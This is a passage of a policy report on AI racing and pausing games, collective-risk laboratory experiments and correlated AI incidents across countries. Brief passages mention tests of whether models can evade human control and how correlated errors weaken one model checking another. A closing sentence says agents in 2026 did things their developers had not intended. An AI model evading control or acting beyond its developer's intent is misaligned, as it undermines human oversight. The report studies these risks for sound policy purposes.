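The game so far assumes that each developer can see the other's progress, but real developers often have stronger models inside the company than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh extend the game so that a new AI model becomes visible, and begins to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag. A developer can then break an agreement to pace and race unseen until the lag runs out. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that it can keep.

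Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive lags only up to a certain length, which with the numbers above is about 10 months at a hazard rate of 0.6 and about six years at 0.9. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) follow their work from within.

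In a companion model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers advance at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the hazard rate exceeds the profit growth it could get by advancing alone. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If developers learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, they lose that assurance, and both may race until disaster strikes.

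They then suppose that each developer thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, both immediate stopping and racing to disaster are possible. When it is high, two rational developers are very unlikely to race forever.

In this model, better monitoring can at first make things worse. A developer that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping, so neither stops first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. This setback occurs at moderate levels of trust and depends on stopping being irreversible. Real developers can resume, so stopping first is less risky for them than in the model.

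### How long a joint pause can last

A further problem with a pause between countries is that they may have less and less time to respond to a secret advance, even while everyone keeps the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example of a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader's AI would go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. The leader's development alone would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. These figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and Gan uses them as illustrations, not estimates.

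The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the gap is G, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap per month, then a follower chasing a leader that has stopped catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

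A follower that relied entirely on its own research at constant speed would close a six-month lead in six months. A follower that gets about 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion needs about 12 months, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan uses 12 months as the catch-up time at the start of a pause, and therefore as the time the leader has to respond to a secret advance by the follower.

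The pause stops research on more capable models, but the countries keep adding chips and data centers. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that begins later starts with more computing power and catches up with the leader sooner. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.7 months after two. A leader that tracked only the gap in capability would miss this change, because the gap stays the same while both countries observe the pause.

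To test whether countries would still keep the agreement, Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other keeps pausing because it does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma, and both race.

Monitoring gives each country a chance to catch the other before the response window closes. If inspectors would detect a cheat m times a month on average, they catch it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1. Cheating doesn't pay if

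m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) = 0.383.

But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race. A country will not agree to monitoring if 27m exceeds 1.5. For both conditions to hold, the window must be at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring cost needed to deter cheating | Payoff left after that cost |
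|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Voluntary support ends at month 18.9, when the payoff in the last column falls below 1, the payoff from racing. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of about 3.4 months is enough to sustain support, which then lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned restart at the end of the 36-month pause is so close that a country that cheats no longer has time to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

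The date when support for the pause ends also depends on other conditions. Support ends at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. But if the two countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, support lasts until month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both.

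Pausing is harder for rivals with equal computing power. A follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so the two could not even begin a pause at the baseline monitoring cost, though they could if that cost were halved. This complicates any agreement between the United States and China, because a narrower gap makes them more likely to need a pause but gives each less time to respond to a breach.

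Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating can still fail to detect it. Under these inputs, such monitoring would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time on the first day of Gan's pause. That is enough to deter a government that weighs average gains and losses, but the other government might not accept a 68 per cent chance that its rival's secret advance would succeed. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times its gain from pausing.

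Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about deterrence by sabotage, in which each country threatens to disrupt a rival's most advanced AI projects. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a country advance without large data centers that others can find and attack. They expect deterrence to give countries time, which they would still need to use to reach an agreement.

### What a country can achieve by pausing alone

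In Gan's example, a one-sided pause works almost as well as a joint one for the first year. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. The leader's models create most of the danger in a race, so the leader can remove much of it by itself.

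In this example, the main benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it. A joint pause can continue beyond that, and if both countries comply, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36.

This favourable result for the one-sided pause depends on Gan's assumption, in the main case, that once one country completes its development, its AI removes the danger from the other country's programme, perhaps by defending against it. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete, the one-sided pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 99 per cent in a race. Even a joint pause of 24 months leaves 79 per cent. A government that cannot protect itself from a rival's unsafe system therefore gains very little from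 making only its own systems safe.

Some domestic rules even raise the risk of a global catastrophe in Gan's model. One rule slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. Another makes researchers work with a model that is several months old, so that the newest one cannot speed up their work. If the follower is left out, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own development causes a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 per cent. But when the follower is racing, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 per cent to 97 per cent under the ceiling and to 87 per cent under the rule on older models.

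This is because both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable and the monthly risk is highest. The follower then catches up, and the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period do better. If the leader puts 5 per cent of its computing power into capability research and 25 per cent into safety throughout, the global chance of disaster falls to 41 per cent. Raising only the safety share to 25 per cent, with computing power taken from serving customers, lowers the chance to 57 per cent without slowing the leader.

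### Does greater danger bring restraint?

In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a higher hazard rate makes pacing easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues, who assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, reach a similar result for two states choosing whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on how much harm each state believes a loss of control would do, compared with the benefit of a safe victory. If both think the harm would be very great, both pause. At intermediate levels of perceived harm, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other. If the harm seems small enough, both race.

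In another possible outcome of their model, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has a good chance of winning anyway and more reason to avoid a disaster, while the follower sees the leader's caution as an opportunity to overtake. As the danger grows, the leader may therefore pause before the follower does. States in the model are also more inclined to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because they are less tempted to gamble on a race they may be unable to win.

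These results agree with Aizenman's theory that parties cooperate when a severe shared threat is close. In Gan's model, however, wanting restraint may not be enough to maintain it. Fear can raise the value of a pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a cheat can use. A pause meant to last for years therefore needs monitoring that improves as the stock of chips grows. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years starting in 2035, far longer than the 18.9 months that Gan's baseline supports.

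Greater danger can also weaken the threat to restart the race, which an agreement to pause depends on. The payoffs in Gan's main game assume milder risks than the simulated ones. If governments instead face an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 per cent under a joint pause, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep pausing than restart the race. Its threat is then not believable, so no amount of monitoring deters the other side. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement has support from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause brings so little benefit that support lasts only until month 0.1.

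Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster may make no difference. In Tan's model, two rivals decide whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of winning a prize of 100 or causing a catastrophe in which each rival loses D. The first to deploy can expect 40 − 0.5D. The rival that waits gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so it can expect −0.5D, which is 40 less whatever the size of D.

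If D is 1,000, the first to deploy has an expected payoff of −460 and the other −500, so each would rush to deploy even though it would never do so without a rival. Tan concludes that warning shots would not stop such a race because they do not reduce the winner's prize. A warning shot might still slow the race by persuading both sides to agree on a pause, but the comparison above does not account for this.

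Tan compares going first with watching the rival go first. If both held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −460. The disaster drops out of the calculation only because each side assumes its rival will deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival may also pace, so the danger still affects the decision. Tan's result applies to the final stage of a race already under way, and suggests that this stage would be a bad time to start negotiating.

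Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival more reason to do the same. If they are right, Tan's comparison could become self-fulfilling, since each side's belief that the race is inevitable would help cause it.

In a case Tan considers, greater danger makes a race more likely because a developer thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If the developer believes that deploying first would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a catastrophe would lower its payoff by 1,000, this belief adds 100 to its expected payoff from going first. Both developers can believe this about themselves, and the more they fear a disaster, the harder they race. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and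 Sam Altman have each justified their companies' efforts partly this way.

Sharing the prize would remove much of the pressure to go first. If the rival that waited received half of it, going first would bring no extra benefit and would still mean a loss of 10. Tan also proposes making developers liable for harm, so that whoever deploys an unsafe system loses more than its rival. Liability could deter carelessness, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

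### More rivals, disputed risks and unequal losses

Most of these models have two players, but several companies develop frontier AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the added danger, because the rest of the loss would fall on its two rivals. When they race, they complete a period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

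If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. Adding more developers makes each one more eager to race. Restraint by one company looks less promising here than the 29 per cent figure suggests for restraint by one country. In the two-country example, the country that pauses has a clear lead and its rival is responsible for little of the danger, whereas the three developers are evenly matched.

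Having more developers need not rule out restraint if they can see and respond to each other's actions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, the last developer still advancing past the critical point would choose to stop. The one before it knows this and stops too, and the same reasoning applies to any number of developers if each sees every stop immediately. In Gan's model, three developers each choose a fixed share of computing power for research, so none can promise to reward a rival's restraint later. Together, the models suggest that monitoring and quick responses are more valuable when there are more rivals.

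The assumption that everyone knows the hazard rate is less realistic. Suppose that one of Fudenberg and Koh's two developers believes the hazard rate is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first will race whatever the second does. Once the second realises this, it will race too, because slowing down alone is worth 0.340 to it and racing is worth 0.345. One sceptic can therefore start a race that the other developer considers disastrous, so shared evidence about risk could matter as much as inspections. People may also disagree about where the danger begins, and experimenters have studied how groups behave when they don't know the threshold.

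Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster ends both developers' profits. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9, but a developer expects to escape harm in half of all disasters. It will then act as if the rate were 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, and prefer to race. Self-protection can therefore undo an agreement in this model, as self-insurance did in the earlier example, unless the reduced rate is still above the lower cutoff.

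Some AI catastrophes would harm some parties more than others. One risk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list is that someone might use a fully controllable AI system to dominate everyone else, which would be a disaster for all except possibly the winner. A country that fears this outcome may also attack first to prevent it. The models of shared disaster fit a loss of control over AI much better than they fit domination or a preemptive attack.

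The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model also ignore harm to anyone else. They would pace more readily if they counted losses to the public as well as their own profits. The model therefore understates how much restraint a concerned developer might show and how much the public would want.

The payoffs Gan assigns to countries are the least certain part of the second model. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and Gan says no evidence guides these numbers. The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

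Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that a lead would bring control. A slightly more capable system may not be enough to dominate a rival with almost equal AI, and spies could steal the leader's model weights before the leader could use them. These doubts matter for Gan's results, which depend heavily on how much control is worth. If it were worth 3 instead of 4, the joint pause would stay viable until about month 30 under the same formulas. If it were worth 2, neither country would gain by cheating, even without inspectors.

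## Laboratory experiments on shared danger and private protection

The players in these models calculate perfectly, unlike real people. Most laboratory experiments on how people handle a shared danger come from climate change research, but the problem is general. A group can avoid a shared disaster if its members together contribute enough, but each member would like the others to contribute most of it.

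### Paying to avoid a known danger

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability they were told at the start. An equal share of the target is €20 per player, or €2 a round.

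When the probability of loss was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one in ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. The failures at lower risk are easy to understand, because players who pay nothing keep €36 on average at 10 per cent and €20 at 50 per cent, as much as they would keep by paying their full share. Aizenman's theory predicts this pattern, in which people paid for protection mainly when disaster was close to certain. But half the groups failed even at 90 per cent, where a group that pays nothing keeps only €4 a head on average.

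Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blamed those failures mainly on the ban on talking. He argued that if the six players could sign a treaty to pay €20 each, none would want to leave it. If one did, the other five could cut their total payment to €84, leaving a gap of €36. The player who left could do no better than fill the gap and keep €4, instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying. The argument assumes that the five can commit to paying exactly €84.

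Barrett's wider prediction is that cooperation depends on whether players know the threshold at which disaster strikes. If everyone knows it and the loss is large enough, a player who pays too little brings the disaster on everyone, including himself. The threat of disaster then acts as a penalty, and the prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination game in which the players only have to agree on who pays what. If nobody knows the threshold, one missing payment only makes disaster slightly more likely, so each player is tempted to keep the money and the prisoners' dilemma returns.

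### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could give the group up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip given paid every player in the group €0.05, but every player lost €15 if the group's total fell below the threshold. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. They then made a single decision about how many chips to give.

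An expensive chip costs the giver €0.95, net of the €0.05 it earns back. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, and the group's total is already inside that range. One more chip then lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which saves the giver €15/R on average. Giving the chip is worthwhile only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore expected groups to succeed when the range was narrower than that and to fail when it was wider.

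The average position of the threshold was 150 chips in every version of the game, and only the players' knowledge of it differed.

| Threshold | Average saving to the giver from one more chip | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the total | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
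| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that collective action held up when players didn't know the size of the loss and collapsed when they didn't know the location of the threshold.

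The dividing line of 15.8 chips is specific to this game. It equals the loss divided by the net cost of one more unit of protection, so if each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, groups should be able to tolerate a range of about 158 chips. By the same logic, people who expect an AI catastrophe to destroy almost everything should be willing to cooperate even if they are very unsure when the danger begins, while those who expect a moderate loss would need to know much more.

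An uncertain threshold for disaster prompts more effort than no threshold, but often not enough to avoid crossing it. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared three versions of the same game. Groups contributed an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 77 when it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. Standard theory predicts no contributions in either of the first two versions. Still, nine of the ten groups that faced an uncertain threshold contributed so little that they were certain to cross it.

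### What an early warning can do

Players in those games never learned more about the danger as they played. Governments may know little about a danger at first and learn more as they get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game that included this kind of learning, played by 240 people at the University of Western Australia. As in Milinski's game, groups of six played ten rounds and each player started with $40, but a group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. In two of the four versions, they also got an unexpected announcement before round 6 that narrowed the possible range of the threshold.

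| What players knew about the threshold | Average total paid by a group | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The imprecise warning had little effect, but the precise one clearly raised contributions. Groups given the precise warning also avoided disaster more often, though with only ten groups in each version, that difference could be due to luck.

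Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, though this was just $22 a player. This is roughly what self-interest predicts, although Hurlstone and colleagues found it worrying. Their game-theoretic model predicted a total of $124.71 for self-interested players, almost exactly what the groups paid. When a group's total is close to $132, each player has about $18 left and would lose $16.20 of it in a disaster. One more dollar lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 24, so on average it saves the player who pays it about 68 cents and the whole group about $4.

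The gap between what players said they would contribute and what they paid also grew with uncertainty. When players knew the threshold exactly or received the precise warning, their proposals, pledges and payments were similar. In the other two versions, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, the share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98 to 18 per cent as the threshold range widened. A broken pledge therefore does not necessarily mean that whoever made it was dishonest from the start. Pledges are harder to keep when nobody can say what harm one missing contribution would do, as is the case for many pledges on AI safety.

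The warning in this experiment also came early enough to be useful, because a group that had paid nothing by round 6 could still have collected $120 by paying the maximum in each of the last five rounds. Real warnings may come too late, as Hurlstone and colleagues note, because the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it.

### Shocks that raise contributions only briefly

A warning shot hurts people as well as informing them. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate* (Milinski and Innocenti, 2026) is the most direct laboratory test of whether repeated losses create lasting cooperation in a group. At the University of Nottingham, 540 students played the collective-risk game in 90 groups of six. Each student had £40, and if a group missed its £120 target, its members faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

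A third of the groups played the ordinary game. For the others, a simulated disaster also struck after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the group had fallen behind an even pace towards the target. In one version, each disaster cost every player £1. In the other, the four disasters cost £1, £4, £8 and £16. Avoiding them cost nothing extra, because the payments that kept a group on pace also counted towards the final target.

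Players paid more around the rounds in which a disaster threatened and less in between. With small disasters, average payments rose above the required £12 a round only in rounds 2 and 6. With growing disasters, they rose above it in rounds 3, 4, 6 and 8, then dropped sharply. Only 9 of 30 groups avoided every small disaster, and 12 of 30 avoided every growing one. Groups that faced disasters reached the final target about as often as groups that didn't. The largest losses made success harder, since all four groups that suffered both the £8 and the £16 disaster missed the target.

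Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to the mix of players in each group. They call players who paid at least £20 over the whole game fair, and those who paid less extortioners. Of the 540 players, 190 (35 per cent) were extortioners. They paid about the same whether or not disasters threatened, and their first payment predicted their total well. In the groups that faced disasters, more than half of the fair players paid extra to cover the shortfall. In one group with four extortioners, the other two players saved everyone by paying £40 and £28, but most groups with that many extortioners could not make up the difference.

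The word "extortioner" implies an intent that the data cannot show, since anyone who paid £18 falls into this category. In any group that just reaches £120 with unequal payments, some players must pay less than £20 and others more. The experiment does show that low contributors did not respond to losses. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), goes further, saying that such people cannot be disciplined. The game did not test this, because players could not punish one another and each disaster cost generous and selfish players the same amount.

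The players also learned nothing from the disasters, because they knew from the start when each one would come, how much it would cost and how likely the final loss was. A real AI accident, by contrast, could persuade a doubtful government that the danger exists. Together with Hurlstone and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that a warning shot is more likely to produce lasting cooperation if people learn from it where the danger begins. If it only causes damage, they may make an effort only until the immediate threat has passed.

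Outside the laboratory, Milinski and Innocenti cite studies that followed the same people in the United Kingdom over time and found that floods and heatwaves strengthened belief in climate change without changing behaviour. Hurlstone and colleagues, however, describe an earlier game by Milinski's team in which a single target halfway through modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one. Intermediate deadlines may therefore help in some forms, but the larger and more recent experiment gives little reason to rely on them.

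Communication between players has worked better. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, three players began by making the maximum payments and three by paying nothing, which left the first three poorer. Without communication, the richer players kept paying too little. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and groups avoided disaster much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit from messages about mood and expectations. Committed free riders in that experiment ignored the messages, but the messages worked by helping cooperative players keep paying when the group fell behind.

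### Buying a private way out

In all these games, players could avoid disaster only by cooperating. Governments and companies can also protect themselves individually, and in theory this self-insurance can replace cooperation. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) gave 7,504 students in 34 countries a choice between cooperating and protecting themselves.

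They put the students into 1,876 groups of four, each with two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor players with 80. Over ten rounds, players could pay towards a public solution, which cost 160 units and protected the whole group, or a private one, which cost 60 and protected only the buyer. They could also pay for both or neither. Anyone without protection at the end lost all their remaining money. A group that paid only for the public solution kept 240 units in total, compared with 160 if all four members bought only private protection.

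The average group kept 86 units, and only 15 groups kept the full 240. About 39 per cent of groups failed to provide the public solution. Of the 1,151 that did, 917 had at least one member who had also bought private protection, so these groups paid for more protection than they needed.

Rich players bought private protection almost twice as often as poor players (62 per cent against 32 per cent), and more often in every country. They also gave a smaller share of their wealth to the public solution, 31 per cent against 40 per cent. Whether they got their wealth through a lottery or through their score in a task made no difference. Poor players suffered most when groups failed. By the end, 16 per cent of them had no protection and lost everything, compared with 6 per cent of the rich.

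A rough calculation shows why wealth mattered so much. If players share the cost of the public solution in proportion to their wealth, a rich player pays 48 units and keeps 72 when the group succeeds. Private protection guarantees that player 60, so contributing is better on average only if the chance of success is above 83 per cent. A poor player pays 32 and keeps 48 when the group succeeds, but keeps only 20 with private protection, so a 42 per cent chance is enough. Groups succeeded 61 per cent of the time, so it made sense for the rich to protect themselves and for the poor to rely on the group, even though all four players would have done better by trusting one another.

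Groups in which nobody bought private protection kept about 167 units, and those in which three members bought it kept about 54. This difference should not be attributed entirely to the purchases, because some players probably bought private protection when they could already see the public effort failing. Every group also had the private option, so the study had no comparison groups without it. Earlier experiments with students in the Netherlands provide better evidence of cause. Malthouse and colleagues report that in one of them, groups were often willing to abolish the private option, and support for the public solution rose when they did.

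Early contributions were associated with success in all 34 countries. Each extra unit a group contributed to the public solution in the first round was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of providing it. Groups also did better when they had more conditional cooperators, people who give more when others have given more. Part of the first result arises because early contributions bring the target closer. But together the two results suggest that a party that moves first may draw others in, provided its early effort goes into shared protection, because early spending on private protection gives nobody else a reason to contribute.

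Climate researchers describe the same choice as one between mitigation, which reduces the danger for everyone, and adaptation, which protects only whoever pays for it. In 2010 Hasson, Löfgren and Visser ran an experiment in which players divided their money between the two, and the chance of disaster fell gradually as the group spent more on mitigation. Making the disaster more severe had no significant effect on mitigation spending. This fits poorly with Aizenman's theory, which predicts more cooperation when the shared loss is larger. The game had no threshold, so each player could still save money at the group's expense however large the loss was.

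### How far the results apply to AI

The danger point for frontier AI is at least as uncertain as in the hardest of these games. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that a threshold existed and that it lay between two numbers on a shared scale. Governments have no agreed scale for how dangerous an AI model is, and some officials doubt that a threshold exists. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon or evade human control could act as early warnings. Based on the evidence above, these tests would help cooperation most if they were precise enough for rivals to accept the same result.

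Some countries are also better able to protect themselves than others. A wealthy country can pay for secure networks, backup systems and stockpiles of medical supplies, while a poorer one may depend on the same AI models without any of these. The wealthy countries include those that host the leading developers, so the governments whose agreement matters most may feel the least need to cooperate. But the 34-country game probably exaggerates the temptation to rely on private protection, because its players could protect themselves completely, which no country could do against a rival's uncontrollable AI system.

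In the collective-risk game, generous players can make up for selfish ones because only the total matters. With AI, one careless developer might cause the disaster however much the others spend on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each independently had the same 35 per cent chance of being uncooperative as the students in Nottingham. All five would be cooperative only about 12 per cent of the time. A group that needs restraint from every member is far more fragile than one that needs only enough money, so it has more need of rules that are binding on members who don't want to cooperate.

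Students playing for about £40 may behave differently from governments and companies with much more at stake, so the proportions of groups that succeeded are a poor guide to what governments would do. The differences between versions of the same game are more informative, because the players were similar and only the rules or the information changed.

The experiments also leave out some of the hardest parts of the AI problem. After every round in Nottingham, each player could see exactly what the others had paid, so nobody needed inspectors. A player who held back money kept it but could not use it to dominate the others, as a state might hope to do with a lead in AI. Both omissions make cooperation look easier than it would be between military rivals. Other omissions make it look harder, because governments can negotiate for months, sign treaties and penalise those who break them, and few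 of these players could do any of that.

The experimenters also designed the disaster to strike all unprotected group members at the same time. This gave the players a common interest that governments facing AI incidents may not have.

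## Do AI incidents strike several countries at once?

How much governments can gain from cooperating depends partly on whether AI incidents strike many countries together or only one at a time.

In the example from the start of the report, two countries each had a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, and their incidents were either independent (correlation 0) or always happened together (correlation 1). For a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the chance that both countries have an incident in the same year is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each country's chance of having one.

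| Correlation | Both have an incident | Exactly one has an incident | Neither has an incident | Chance that a stricken country has an unharmed partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Mutual aid becomes less valuable as the correlation between countries' incidents rises. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of an incident each year, and loses 100 if it has one, or 60 if an unharmed partner sends help. Ignoring what the helper spends, each country can expect to lose 6.4 a year if incidents are independent, 8.2 at a correlation of 0.5, and 10 at a correlation of 1. The promise of help is therefore worth 3.6 a year to each country if incidents are independent, and nothing if they are perfectly correlated. Countries hit by the same shock can sometimes still help each other if one has what the others lack. When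 banks abroad ran short of dollars in 2008, for example, the US central bank could still supply them.

Joint prevention becomes more attractive if the correlation comes from a shared fault. Suppose one fault always affects both countries, and repairing it costs 15 a year. Neither country would pay 15 alone to save 10, but together they would save 20 and could share the cost. If each country had a separate fault, neither would have much reason to pay for the other's repair.

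Correlation also changes when governments notice the danger. With twenty such countries, an average of two suffer an incident each year, whatever the correlation. If the incidents are independent, about 96 years in 100 have incidents in no more than four countries, which leaves at least sixteen able to help. If one fault always strikes all twenty, about nine years in ten have no incidents, and in the other year every country suffers one. Governments therefore see incidents in fewer years when the danger is correlated, which makes early agreement harder if, as Aizenman argues, they cooperate mainly when a threat looks close.

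### How one fault can reach many countries

The simplest way for an AI incident to strike several countries at once is through a single model used in all of them. In its *Economic Index* report of September 2025, Anthropic reported that the United States accounted for about 22 per cent of the use of its model Claude, and India, in second place, for about 7 per cent. A faulty update to Claude would therefore mostly affect people outside the United States, where Anthropic is based. But when a developer hosts a model itself, it can repair or withdraw it for everyone, often within hours.

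Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. A flaw stays in each copy until its user replaces it. Longpre and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Over roughly the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models made up about 17 per cent of downloads and American developers' models about 16 per cent. These figures indicate exposure to a shared fault but not how much harm it would do, because they don't show where people run the models or what they use them for.

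Countries also share the cloud services and software that AI models depend on. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many of the world's websites, disrupted services for several hours. ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users, although they come from rival developers and neither model had failed, so an office that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could have even wider effects, since computers in many countries rely on the same algorithms.

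Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

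This matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. If each model misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, both miss the same request 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5 per cent, so the second model adds much less protection than it seems to. The study's finding that models give matching answers on a test is a reason to expect incidents in several countries at once, but nobody has yet measured how often such matches lead to correlated harm.

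Incidents can also cross borders through AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out long tasks, such as searching the web or writing and running code, with little supervision. An agent can reach a computer abroad as easily as one nearby. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 both involved agents doing things their developer had not intended.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

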